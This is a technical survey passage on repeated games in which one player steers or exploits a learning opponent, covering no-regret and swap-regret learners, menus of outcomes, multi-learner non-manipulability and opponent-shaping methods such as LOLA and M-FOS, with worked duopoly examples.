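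Firm 1 produces 9 for the first 200 of 1,000 rounds and 6 for the rest. In the first phase, firm 2 produces 1.5 and firm 1 earns 13.5 a round. When firm 1 cuts its output to 6, its average output is still close to 9, so firm 2 expands slowly, to 2.25 at round 400 and 2.7 at round 1,000. Firm 1's profit per round jumps to 27 after the cut and then declines to 19.8.

| Firm 1's play | Firm 1's average profit | Firm 2's average profit |
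|---|---|---|
| Nash output of 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 throughout | 18 | 9 |
| 9 for 200 rounds, then 6 | 20.0 | 7.3 |

Firm 2's external regret is again about zero, because the best fixed output, 2.7, would also have earned an average of 7.3. If firm 1 kept producing 6 after round 1,000, firm 2's output would approach 3 and firm 1's profit would approach 18. The attack temporarily adds to firm 1's gain from commitment, and then the players drift to the ordinary Stackelberg outcome.

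### Steering as a control problem

To predict a mean-based victim, an attacker needs only the running total of the payoff for each of the victim's actions. Deng and colleagues treat these totals as the state of a system that the attacker steers. Only the differences between totals matter, so a victim with N actions has a state with N − 1 dimensions.

In the three-action game, Right's total is always 0, so the state can be plotted as the point (Left's total, Mid's total). Playing Top moves the point by (+0.1, −1), and playing Bottom moves it by (−1, +1). The plane is divided into three regions, each named after the action with the highest total there. The attacker earns 0 in the Left region and −2 in the Mid region. In the Right region, it earns 2 from Bottom and −2 from Top. It therefore profits only when it plays Bottom in the Right region, but playing Bottom from the starting point (0,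 0) leads straight into the Mid region. The attacker first plays Top until the point reaches (50, −500). Playing Bottom from there takes the point through the Right region for 450 rounds.

Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the best average payoff of any such path, whichever mean-based rule the victim uses. No schedule fixed in advance can guarantee more against all such rules. Two facts simplify the search for a good path. First, the attacker can merge steps within one region. For example, playing Top with probability 10/11 for the first 550 rounds, with a slight adjustment to keep Left ahead of Right, takes the point directly to (0, −450) for the same payoff. Second, doubling the length of every phase doubles the total payoff without changing the average.

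They conjecture that the best path always takes one of two simple forms. In one, it starts at the origin and has at most N steps, each in a different region. In the other, it repeats a cycle of at most N steps that ends at its starting point or at a multiple of that point, so each cycle may be longer than the last.

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) formulates the attacker's problem as a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a standard tool of control theory. At each moment, the attacker should choose the action that maximizes the sum of its immediate payoff and the resulting change in how much the victim's state is worth to the attacker.

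### How hard it is to plan an attack

A person can work out the best plan for the three-action game by hand. In large general-sum games, finding even a nearly optimal plan can be intractable for an attacker who knows both payoff tables and the victim's learning rule.

The first proof, by Assos and colleagues in 2024, concerns a victim that always best-responds to the history of play. The proof reduces finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start, to the attacker's planning problem. The attacker can earn T over T rounds if the network has such a route, and at most T − 1 otherwise. This one-point difference hardly matters in a long game, and the victim's learning rule is not no-regret.

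Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both limitations. They showed that, unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm for playing against multiplicative weights falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round in some games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this result to all mean-based learners whose γ shrinks fast enough, and to attackers that may randomise. In their game, the attacker has to activate points of a network before it can collect rewards from them. The victim has extra actions that limit these rewards if the attacker has activated two linked points. Finding a nearly optimal plan would therefore mean finding a large set of points with no links between them, which is a well-known hard problem.

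These results give a potential victim little protection. They concern worst-case games with many actions, and researchers have found efficient attacks for auctions and contracts, where the payoffs have more structure. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) looks for tractable cases among games that are one step more complex than zero-sum games. An attacker that cannot find the best plan can still commit to a Stackelberg strategy, which linear programming finds efficiently.

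### Zero-sum games and victims with two actions

Deng and colleagues prove that in two cases no attacker can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-regret learner. One is a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so any gain for the attacker is a loss for the victim. A no-regret victim does almost as well as the best fixed action against the attacker's average play, so by the minimax theorem the attacker can't earn more than the value of the game in the long run.

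The other case is a victim with only two actions, A and B. It can revise its play in three ways, by always using A, always using B, or swapping the two. The regret for swapping is the sum of the regrets for the other two revisions. A victim with no external regret therefore has no swap regret either, so no attacker can get more than the Stackelberg value against it. The attack on the three-action game needs the third action because Mid's bad record in the rounds when the victim played Left offsets the victim's regret of 450 for playing Right instead of Mid.

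Assos and colleagues nevertheless find that an attacker can gain something in zero-sum games. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues ruling out a lasting gain per round, because Assos and colleagues measure the total gain over a finite game.

When the victim learns by replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, the attacker's total payoff depends only on its average strategy, so a constant strategy is optimal. If the victim has m actions and step size η, the attacker can earn at most ln(m)/η more in total than it would by getting the value of the game throughout, however long they play. This gain comes from the time the victim needs to give up bad actions. Suppose the victim in matching pennies has a third action that always loses 1. If the attacker plays heads and tails half the time each, it gains ln(3/2)/η from the victim's early use of this action,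 or about 4 points in total when η is 0.1.

In discrete time, an attacker can gain in ordinary matching pennies too. Suppose the victim is the matching player and uses multiplicative weights, weighting each action by e^(η × its total payoff so far), while the attacker alternates between heads and tails. Before each heads, the victim's totals are equal, so it plays heads and tails with probability ½ each. After the attacker plays heads, the victim is more likely to play heads, but the attacker plays tails next. The attacker therefore gains an expected tanh(η), or roughly η, every second round, for a total of about ηT/2 over T rounds.

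With a step size fixed at 0.1, the attacker would earn 0.05 a round forever. But multiplicative weights is no-regret only if its step size is smaller in longer games, and the gain per round then vanishes:

| Rounds | Step size | Attacker's total gain | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.0005 |

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, show that both sources of gain exist for a broad family of learning rules. The attacker's gain is proportional to 1/η from slow learning and to ηT from overreaction, where η is the victim's step size. The victim can lower one only by raising the other, so its best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√T, which leaves the attacker a total gain of order √T.

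Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* that, under certain conditions, the attacker still gains an amount of order √T when the victim's information contains errors, even if the attacker never observes those errors. The paper compares the victim to a goalkeeper who relies on inaccurate reports about a penalty taker.

Planning is also much easier than in general-sum games. The attacker can simply play the best reply to the victim's current mixed strategy in every round. This earns at least the value of the game each round, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the total falls short of the optimum by at most the victim's regret bound.

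### When the attacker does not know the victim's payoffs

So far the attacker has known the victim's payoffs, but a firm, for example, rarely knows its rival's costs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar) proves that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's payoffs has no guarantee of reaching the Stackelberg value against a general no-regret learner.

There are two games with the same payoffs for the attacker but different payoffs for the victim such that, for any algorithm the attacker might use, some no-regret learner makes the attacker fall short of the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of them. A no-regret learner may make mistakes in a vanishing share of rounds, so it can give misleading replies during a short test without losing its no-regret guarantee. The attacker could make the test longer, but a test that takes up a fixed share of the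 game may itself reduce the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount per round.

The same paper shows that the attacker can steer the victim if it can estimate the victim's payoffs accurately in a vanishing share of the rounds. It needs to know only which reply is best against each strategy. It then commits to a strategy slightly to the safe side of the Stackelberg strategy, as firm 1 did when it sometimes produced 8 instead of 7. A wider safety margin gives up more payoff in every round but leaves less room for the victim's mistakes. If the victim's regret is at most f(T), the best margin gives a total shortfall of order √(T·f(T)), not counting the payoff lost during estimation. With f(T) = √T and ignoring constants, this is 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 a round, and the shortfall per round falls as the game gets longer. The paper also shows that this rate is essentially the best possible.

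Estimation can be easy when the learning rule is partly known. In the two-firm market, suppose firm 1 knows that firm 2 follows its profit gradient with a step size of 0.1, but does not know firm 2's unit cost. Firm 1 currently produces 6 and firm 2 produces 4. Firm 2's next output is 3.8 if it has no costs and 3.5 if its unit cost is 3. Firm 1 can therefore infer the cost from a single update and work out its own best commitment, which is an output of 6 if firm 2 has no costs and 7.5 if firm 2's unit cost is 3.

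*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* proves two results of this kind. The first covers games in which each player has two actions and the victim always shifts towards the better reply to the attacker's last move. The attacker uses binary search to find the strategy that makes the victim indifferent between its actions, halving the remaining range with each test. The second covers mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods that includes multiplicative weights. If the attacker knows the step sizes and the form of the update, it can try each of its actions in turn and calculate the victim's payoffs from the resulting changes in the victim's strategy. If the victim's updates contain random noise, even noise it adds on purpose, the attacker only has to repeat each test and average the results.

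Mean-based learners are difficult to test because earlier rounds keep influencing their choices. In the three-action game, an attacker that switched to Bottom after 500 rounds of Top would see the victim play Left for 50 rounds and then Right for 450. Throughout the 500 rounds after the switch, the attacker would see no sign that the best reply to Bottom is Mid. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) therefore has the attacker test only strategies close to its current one and move gradually towards higher payoffs. This avoids the exponential running times of some methods that search for the best commitment overall, but the attacker may end up with a strategy that is better only than similar ones.

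### Markov games

The attacks and hardness results above apply to Markov games with a single state. With more states, the attacker's problem is larger because the victim may keep separate totals for each state, and the attacker's actions affect both these totals and which state comes next.

This extra influence does not always help the attacker. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) studies symmetric zero-sum Markov games, in which swapping the two players' actions reverses the payoff. The learner never sees the payoffs. In each state, it counts how often each joint action has occurred and tries to make its mirror image equally common, for example by playing Paper against Rock as often as it has played Rock against Paper, so that gains and losses roughly cancel. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even though it treats each state as a separate matrix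 game and ignores how the opponent's moves affect the next state. The argument depends on this symmetry, which general-sum games such as the two-firm market lack.

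## Learning rules that resist manipulation

In the three-action game, the victim had no external regret but a large swap regret. Deng and colleagues proved that a lasting attack requires swap regret, because no attacker can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner's average swap regret goes to zero.

### Why low swap regret protects a learner

Hartline proves this by sorting the rounds into groups according to the victim's action. For each action b, let β(b) be the share of rounds in which the victim played b. Let ρ(b) be how much more per round it would have earned in that group with the best single replacement for b. The average swap regret is then

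r = Σ_b β(b) ρ(b).

Each ρ(b) is at least zero, because b counts as a replacement for itself. So if r is small, each action is either rare or close to a best response to the attacker's average play within that action's group.

Next, let W(b, ρ) be the most the attacker can earn per round when the victim plays b and b is within ρ of a best response. If ρ is zero, b is a best response, so the attacker earns at most the Stackelberg value V. A larger ρ allows the attacker more strategies, but in a finite game W is the solution of a linear program and rises at a limited rate. Some constant C therefore satisfies W(b, ρ) ≤ V + Cρ for every action. Adding up the groups, the attacker's average payoff is at most

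Σ_b β(b) [V + Cρ(b)] = V + Cr,

which approaches V as r goes to zero.

In the whole-number version of the two-firm market, V is 21, which firm 1 earns by producing 7 while firm 2 produces 2. If firm 1's average output is m in the rounds where firm 2 produces 2, firm 2 would have earned an extra 7 − m per round by producing 3 instead. So if firm 2's average regret over those rounds is ρ, m is at least 7 − ρ. For ρ up to 1, firm 1 does best by mixing outputs of 6 and 7, which earns it an average of 21 + 3ρ. The same calculation for firm 2's other outputs gives an overall limit of 21 + 3.5r on firm 1's average profit.

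External regret gives no such limit, because a replacement's losses in one group can offset its gains in another, as Mid's did in the three-action game.

### Building a no-swap-regret learner

In 2007 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its k actions, and copy a looks for the best replacement for action a. In every round, copy a recommends playing each action b with some probability q(b | a). The learner then plays according to probabilities p that satisfy

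p(b) = Σ_a p(a) q(b | a) for every action b.

Such probabilities always exist. With them, playing action b with probability p(b) is equivalent to picking copy a with probability p(a) and following its advice. For example, suppose there are two actions, and copy 1 recommends action 1 with probability 0.9 while copy 2 recommends it with probability 0.3. The learner plays action 1 with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

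After the round, copy a receives every action's reward multiplied by p(a). Its no-regret guarantee means that, on its share of play, it does nearly as well as if any one fixed action had replaced a throughout. The copies' rewards add up to the learner's own, so the learner's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets.

With multiplicative weights and rewards between 0 and 1, average swap regret after T rounds is at most 2√(k ln k / T), by a refined version of this argument. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.036, compared with 0.02 for external regret. The construction also defeats the attack on the three-action game, because the copy for Right has almost no record from the first phase and soon moves to Mid.

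### Menus

The share of rounds in which each joint action occurs determines both players' average payoffs. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) defines a learning rule's menu as the set of long-run distributions of joint actions that an opponent can induce against it, including mixtures of them. An attacker who knows the rule can choose the distribution on the menu that gives it the highest average payoff. For example, if firm 2 always produces 4, its menu contains every mixture of firm 1's outputs, each paired with 4.

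A closed convex set of outcomes is a menu for some learning rule exactly when, for every attacker strategy x, it contains an outcome in which the attacker plays x and the learner independently plays some reply. This condition is necessary because an attacker can play x forever. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that it is sufficient using David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem, which gives conditions under which a player can force the average result of a repeated game into a given set. To add outcomes to a menu, the learner follows an agreed schedule of moves and returns to its original rule if the opponent departs from the schedule.

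A no-swap-regret rule's menu consists of the pairs "attacker plays x, learner best-responds to x" and mixtures of these pairs. Every no-regret rule's menu includes these pairs, because the rule learns to best-respond to an opponent that always plays x. All no-swap-regret rules therefore have the same menu, and no other no-regret rule has a smaller one, so a stricter kind of regret cannot shrink the menu further. The proof excludes degenerate games, such as those in which the learner has two identical actions.

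Menus give a second proof that these rules are non-manipulable. The attacker's average payoff is linear in the shares of joint actions, so no mixture of pairs gives it a higher average payoff than the best single pair, which it can get by playing the same strategy x in every round. Earlier work proved the converse, that a no-regret rule with lasting swap regret is manipulable in some game.

### Pareto-optimal rules

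A smaller menu limits the attacker, but whether it helps the learner depends on what the attacker wants. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a learner that knows its own payoffs but not the attacker's. A learning rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule earns the learner at least as much against every possible attacker and more against some.

All no-swap-regret rules are Pareto-optimal. Multiplicative weights is not always Pareto-optimal, because in some games another rule dominates it. A no-regret rule whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when the items worst for the learner are the same as on the no-swap-regret menu. If the menu has an extra corner among its worst items, the learner can remove it. An attacker who would have chosen that corner must then choose something else, which is never worse for the learner and is sometimes better.

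The learner can add items that are not among the worst without losing Pareto-optimality, so there are infinitely many Pareto-optimal rules. Even a crude rule, such as always playing the learner's part of its favourite outcome, is Pareto-optimal, though it can have high regret. Firm 2's favourite outcome is to produce 6 while firm 1 produces nothing. If firm 2 always produces 6, a profit-maximising rival produces 3 and firm 2 earns 18, the leader's profit. But against a rival that always produces 8, firm 2 earns nothing, whereas producing 2 would earn it 4.

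### Private information and sequences of moves

In a Bayesian game, players have private information, such as their costs. In an extensive-form game, such as poker, they make several moves in sequence. A strategy in these games is a plan that covers every situation the player could face, and swap regret no longer has a single obvious definition.

Suppose a seller has either high or low costs and charges a high price half the time whatever its costs. This behaviour could be an even mixture of the plans "always charge the high price" and "always charge the low price", or of "charge the high price only when costs are high" and "charge the high price only when costs are low". A rule that replaces whole plans can give different results for the two mixtures, even though the seller's behaviour is the same.

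Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) introduced polytope swap regret in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. It measures regret using the description of the learner's play that is most favourable to the learner in each round. A learner that keeps this regret low is non-manipulable, but they left open whether every non-manipulable learner must keep it low.

In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) propose a weaker measure, profile swap regret. They split the average joint play into pairs of a learner strategy and an attacker strategy, then add up what the learner would gain by best-responding in each pair. Profile swap regret is the smallest total across all such splits. For a learner that sees the attacker's strategies, low profile swap regret is both necessary and sufficient for non-manipulability.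 A learner that sees only what its own strategies would have earned needs low polytope swap regret.

Computing profile swap regret from a completed record of play is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can keep the total over T rounds to order √T. The algorithm only has to push average play towards the set of outcomes with no profile swap regret, which does not require computing the regret exactly. In matrix games, a mediator could recommend any outcome that no-swap-regret learners reach, but in these larger games, learners with low profile swap regret can reach outcomes that no mediator could implement.

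### Several learners facing one attacker

In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider an online marketplace whose owner may try to steer the sellers' pricing algorithms. They call a group of learning rules jointly non-manipulable if an attacker, such as this owner, can do as well in the long run with a constant strategy as with any changing one. Earlier results for several learners covered only single-item auctions.

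Low swap regret for each learner is not enough to prevent manipulation. In one counterexample, two learners and an attacker each show heads or tails. Each learner earns 1 for matching the attacker, and the attacker earns 1 when the learners differ from each other. Both learners run the same Blum–Mansour algorithm on the same history, so they show heads with the same probability p and differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½.

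If the attacker alternates between heads and tails, its record stays balanced, p stays very close to ½, and it earns almost ½ per round. If it tosses a fair coin instead, one side gets ahead by chance, typically by about √T after T rounds. The learners' step size is 1/√T, so this imbalance moves p away from ½ by an amount that does not vanish as T grows. The attacker therefore earns about 0.015 less per round than by alternating, and a biased coin does even worse. Alternating instead of tossing a fair coin barely lowers the learners' payoffs, since each still matches the attacker about half the time.

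The single-learner proof fails with several learners because their moves can be correlated through their shared history. Even if no learner can gain by swapping actions, the outcome need not be a mixture of results the attacker could get from constant strategies.

Collina and colleagues construct rules that avoid this. Their target set contains outcomes in which the attacker plays some strategy and the learners reply with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, together with mixtures of these outcomes. The basic algorithm repeats three steps each round:

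1. Add up the differences so far between actual play and a sequence of points in the target set.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of an artificial game in which the learners keep their own payoffs and the attacker is rewarded for increasing the accumulated difference.
3. Have each learner play its part of that equilibrium, and use the equilibrium as the next target point.

Because the artificial attacker is already best-responding, no move by the real attacker can push play further than the target point in the direction of the accumulated difference. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the target set, or 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. The learners need only the public record of the attacker's moves and a common way of choosing among equilibria, not shared random numbers.

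The last part of the construction is an opening phase, in which the attacker uses the frequency of one of its actions to signal which equilibrium it wants. With a constant strategy, it can then reach any single outcome in which the learners reply with a Nash equilibrium. A constant strategy cannot reach every mixture of these outcomes, but no mixture gives the attacker a higher payoff than the best outcome in it. The rules are therefore jointly non-manipulable, but the opening phase can also raise the attacker's payoff. In the coin game, a fair coin leaves both learners indifferent, so they are in equilibrium with each other if one always shows heads and the other always shows tails. The attacker can select this equilibrium and earn 1 per round, twice what it earned by alternating.

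Because a learner may also abandon the scheme, each learner explores a little and compares its rewards with what it would expect if the others were complying. If the gap grows too large, it switches permanently to a Blum–Mansour algorithm that needs only that learner's own rewards. The learner keeps its no-swap-regret guarantee whatever the others do, but joint non-manipulability requires everyone to comply.

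Computing a Nash equilibrium every round takes a lot of computation, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this difficulty. Their proof starts with two learners playing any two-player game and adds an attacker that sees their current mixed strategies. The attacker picks one learner and one fixed action, and receives whatever that learner would gain by switching to that action. Its best payoff in a round therefore equals the largest gain available to either learner, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

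A constant attacker strategy earns nothing in the long run against no-regret learners in this game. If the learners are also jointly non-manipulable, a changing strategy must earn almost nothing too, so the learners' strategies must be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. An efficient rule of this kind could therefore be used to compute approximate Nash equilibria efficiently in every two-player game. That would give fast randomised algorithms for all PPAD problems, which computer scientists consider unlikely.

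The scheme also requires the learners to know one another's payoffs and the length of the game. Its guarantee on average regret contains a term of order 1/log T, where T is the number of rounds. Doubling a million-round game reduces this term by only about 5%. Collina and colleagues rule out shared randomness partly because regulators restrict the information that competitors may exchange. Sellers that agreed on a common algorithm and disclosed their payoffs to each other could face the same objection.

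### What the guarantee leaves out

A non-manipulable learner can still end up in an exploitative outcome. For example, the menu of every no-regret rule includes the commitment outcome in which firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 earns only 9, because firm 2 is best-responding there.

The protection can also take a long time to arrive, because the constant C may be very large. Hartline gives this example, with the leader's payoff first and ε a small positive number:

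| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The follower prefers Right whenever the leader plays Up with positive probability, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But a follower that always plays Left against Up has a swap regret of only ε per round, while the leader earns 1. The constant is therefore 1/ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the follower uses the Blum–Mansour construction, set up for rewards between 0 and 1. Its regret guarantee falls below 0.01 per round only after about 55,000 rounds, and until then it does not rule out the leader earning 1 per round. Guaranteeing that the leader earns at most 0.1 per round takes about 5.5 million rounds.

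The guarantee tightens slowly even in the whole-number market, where C is only 3.5. If firm 2 chooses among outputs from 1 to 6, its rewards range from 0 to 36. After 10,000 rounds, the refined Blum–Mansour bound allows a swap regret of about 2.4 per round, so firm 1's profit could be as high as 29. After a million rounds, the limit on that profit is about 21.8. These are worst-case figures, and a learner's actual regret may be much lower.

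Large games are harder still. The earlier Markov game with about a million deterministic policies would require about a million copies of the no-regret algorithm if each policy counted as an action, and bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take nearly six billion episodes. The theorems also do not cover deep reinforcement learning agents, which usually lack any regret guarantee.

### Safe rules and rules tuned to likely opponents

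*Menus*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, surveys this work and describes no-swap-regret rules as an "optimal" commitment for robust learning against a strategic opponent. A learner with some information about its opponent's aims can sometimes do better with a manipulable rule.

In the whole-number market, a no-swap-regret firm 2 earns only 6 against a profit-maximising rival, which produces 7. Suppose it instead offers to alternate between two pairs of outputs, and switches permanently to a no-swap-regret rule if firm 1 departs from the schedule:

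| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rounds | 7 | 1 | 28 | 4 |
| Even rounds | 3 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Average | 5 | 2.5 | 21.5 | 12 |

Firm 1 accepts, because 21.5 is more than the 21 it could otherwise get. Firm 2's profit doubles, and it has no external regret, since it could not have earned more than 12 with any fixed output against the same moves. Its swap regret is 1 per round, because it could have earned 6 in the odd rounds by producing 2. Both firms prefer this result even though the rule is manipulable, but buyers are worse off because the average price rises from 3 to 4.5.

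*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to find the best offers of this kind. The learner has a list of possible opponent types and a probability for each, and it chooses one outcome for each type. Each outcome must leave the learner with no external regret, and the type must like it at least as much as the other types' outcomes and everything on the no-swap-regret menu. These conditions are linear, so the learner can compute the best no-regret rule in polynomial time. The no-swap-regret rule is among the candidates, so the chosen rule does at least as well on average as the no-swap-regret rule if the learner's probabilities are correct.

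Firm 2 can lose by making the offer if it is wrong about its rival's costs. Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of 3. Against a no-swap-regret rival, firm 1 does best by producing 3 while firm 2 produces 4, which earns them profits of 6 and 20. The alternating schedule would give firm 1 a profit of 6.5, so it accepts the offer, and firm 2 earns only 12. Making the offer therefore gains firm 2 6 if firm 1 has no costs and loses it 8 if firm 1's unit cost is 3. If these are the only two possibilities, the offer raises firm 2's expected profit only if the probability that firm 1 has no costs is above 4/7.

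Dropping the no-regret requirement gives the learner more options, including fixed rules such as always producing 6, but makes the best rule harder to find. The known method is efficient only when the game or the list of opponent types is small. An exception is when the learner wants to maximise its payoff against the worst type on its list. For this goal, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that approaches the maximum without computing it. The algorithm starts with an optimistic target and lowers it whenever the opponent's play shows that the target is unachievable.

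## Shaping an opponent's learning

In the example of the two firms, someone had to work out in advance that firm 1 should hold its output at 6 to steer firm 2 to an output of 3. In opponent shaping, the attacker learns for itself which behaviour moves the other agent's learning in a direction that benefits the attacker. Much of the research aims to make self-interested agents cooperate, but the same methods can produce exploitative outcomes.

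### Looking one step ahead

The best-known method, LOLA, comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, its next update is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

A naive agent 1 would try to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after agent 2's next update. For small updates this is approximately

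V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Agent 1's behaviour affects agent 2's gradient, so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update, in which δ is agent 1's own step size:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁].

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. In the second, the shaping term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's behaviour redirects agent 2's next update, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 moves in a given direction. The full derivative has a third term, because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues left it out.

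In the two-firm market, the parameters are simply the outputs. Each extra unit from firm 2 lowers the price of everything firm 1 sells, so ∇₂V₁ is −x₁. Each extra unit from firm 1 lowers firm 2's gradient by 1, so ∇₁∇₂V₂ is −1. The shaping term is therefore ηx₁, and firm 1's update becomes

x₁ ← x₁ + δ(12 − 2x₁ − x₂ + ηx₁).

A naive firm 2 settles at (12 − x₁)/2. Substituting this and setting the bracket to zero gives

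x₁ = 6 / (1.5 − η).

| Step size firm 1 assumes (η) | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 4.29 | 3.86 | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

With η = 0 the shaping term disappears and the firms reach the Nash equilibrium. With η = 0.5 they reach the Stackelberg outcome, because a gradient step of that size would take firm 2 to its best response, so firm 1's one-step prediction captures firm 2's full reaction. With η = 0.75 firm 1 overestimates firm 2's reaction and expands too far. Its profit falls back to 16, while firm 2's falls to 4.

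*COLA* (2022) points out that η is the learning rate the LOLA agent assumes, which may differ from the real one. In this market, firm 2's real learning rate doesn't affect where the firms settle, provided they settle. If the real rate is 0.1 and firm 1 assumes the correct value, firm 1 gains only about 0.5 from shaping, because LOLA counts only the first of firm 2's many small updates. Firm 1 would gain more by wrongly assuming a rate of 0.5. But if firm 2 isn't learning and always produces 4, that assumption leads firm 1 to produce 5.33 and earn 14.2, less than it would earn without shaping.

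LOLA also needs agent 2's parameters and reward function. If the parameters are hidden, the agent can estimate them from agent 2's past actions, but it then performs worse. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Pairs of LOLA agents that could see each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for pairs that had to estimate them. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

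In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, shaping a naive learner benefited both agents. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

### A whole run of learning as one episode

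A shaper can look further ahead by treating the opponent's learning as a game in its own right. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, call this the meta-game, and their method M-FOS:

- a step of the meta-game is one full episode of the ordinary game, after which the opponent updates its policy;
- the state consists of both agents' current policies;
- the shaper's action is its policy for the next episode;
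- the reward is the shaper's return in that episode.

In the matrix games, one run of the meta-game covered 100 updates by the opponent. The shaper trained over many runs with either a standard reinforcement learning algorithm or a genetic algorithm. It did not need a formula for the opponent's learning rule because it could observe the rule's effects. It saw the opponent's current policy in the matrix games, but only the opponent's past behaviour in the Coin Game.

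With the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner. The learner averaged −2.14, below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the naive learner, even with exact knowledge of its update. M-FOS first copied the learner's last move until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner changed its policy too slowly to keep up. Like the attack on the three-action game, this one depends on continual change, so it doesn't lead to a stable outcome. When the opponent instead best-responded to each new policy, M-FOS settled on extortion and averaged −0.71.

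M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to direct it between episodes. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaced both with a single recurrent network called SHAPER. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only for a new opponent, so it can store information about both the current episode and how the opponent has changed over earlier ones.

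The second kind of memory is necessary in games like matching pennies. Without it, a shaper must use the same policy throughout the opponent's learning, and the opponent learns the best reply. In a grid-world version of matching pennies, the Good Shepherd, an earlier method of this kind, averaged 0 against naive learners, while SHAPER averaged 0.14. In a grid-world prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER and its naive opponent earned 22.4 and 21.5 per episode, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners trained together. In the Coin Game, SHAPER earned 4.6 and its opponent −3.4. SHAPER maximised only its own return, so whether the opponent gained or lost depended on the game. The Good Shepherd did better than SHAPER in the Coin Game, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the game is a poor test of shaping because simple strategies succeed in it.

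### Influencing the limit of learning

A shaper that plans over a fixed number of updates, or discounts future rewards, may neglect influence that benefits it only after a long time. Kim and colleagues therefore have the shaper maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, which depends only on the behaviour the agents eventually settle into, whether fixed or cyclical.

In one test, Kim and colleagues used the game Bach or Stravinsky, pairing a shaper with a Q-learner that initially preferred Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, the shaper gets 2 and the Q-learner gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0. Suppose the Q-learner's estimates are 2 for Stravinsky and 0.5 for Bach, its step size is 0.1, and it never explores. If the shaper keeps choosing Bach, the estimate for Stravinsky falls below 0.5 after 14 rounds.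 The Q-learner then switches to Bach, and the shaper earns 2 a round instead of the 1 it would get from Stravinsky. A shaper with a discount factor below about 0.95 would value these later gains less than the payoffs it gave up while waiting, so it would settle for Stravinsky. In the experiments, Kim and colleagues' agent consistently waited and reached Bach, while an agent that modelled the Q-learner's learning but discounted future rewards often settled for Stravinsky.

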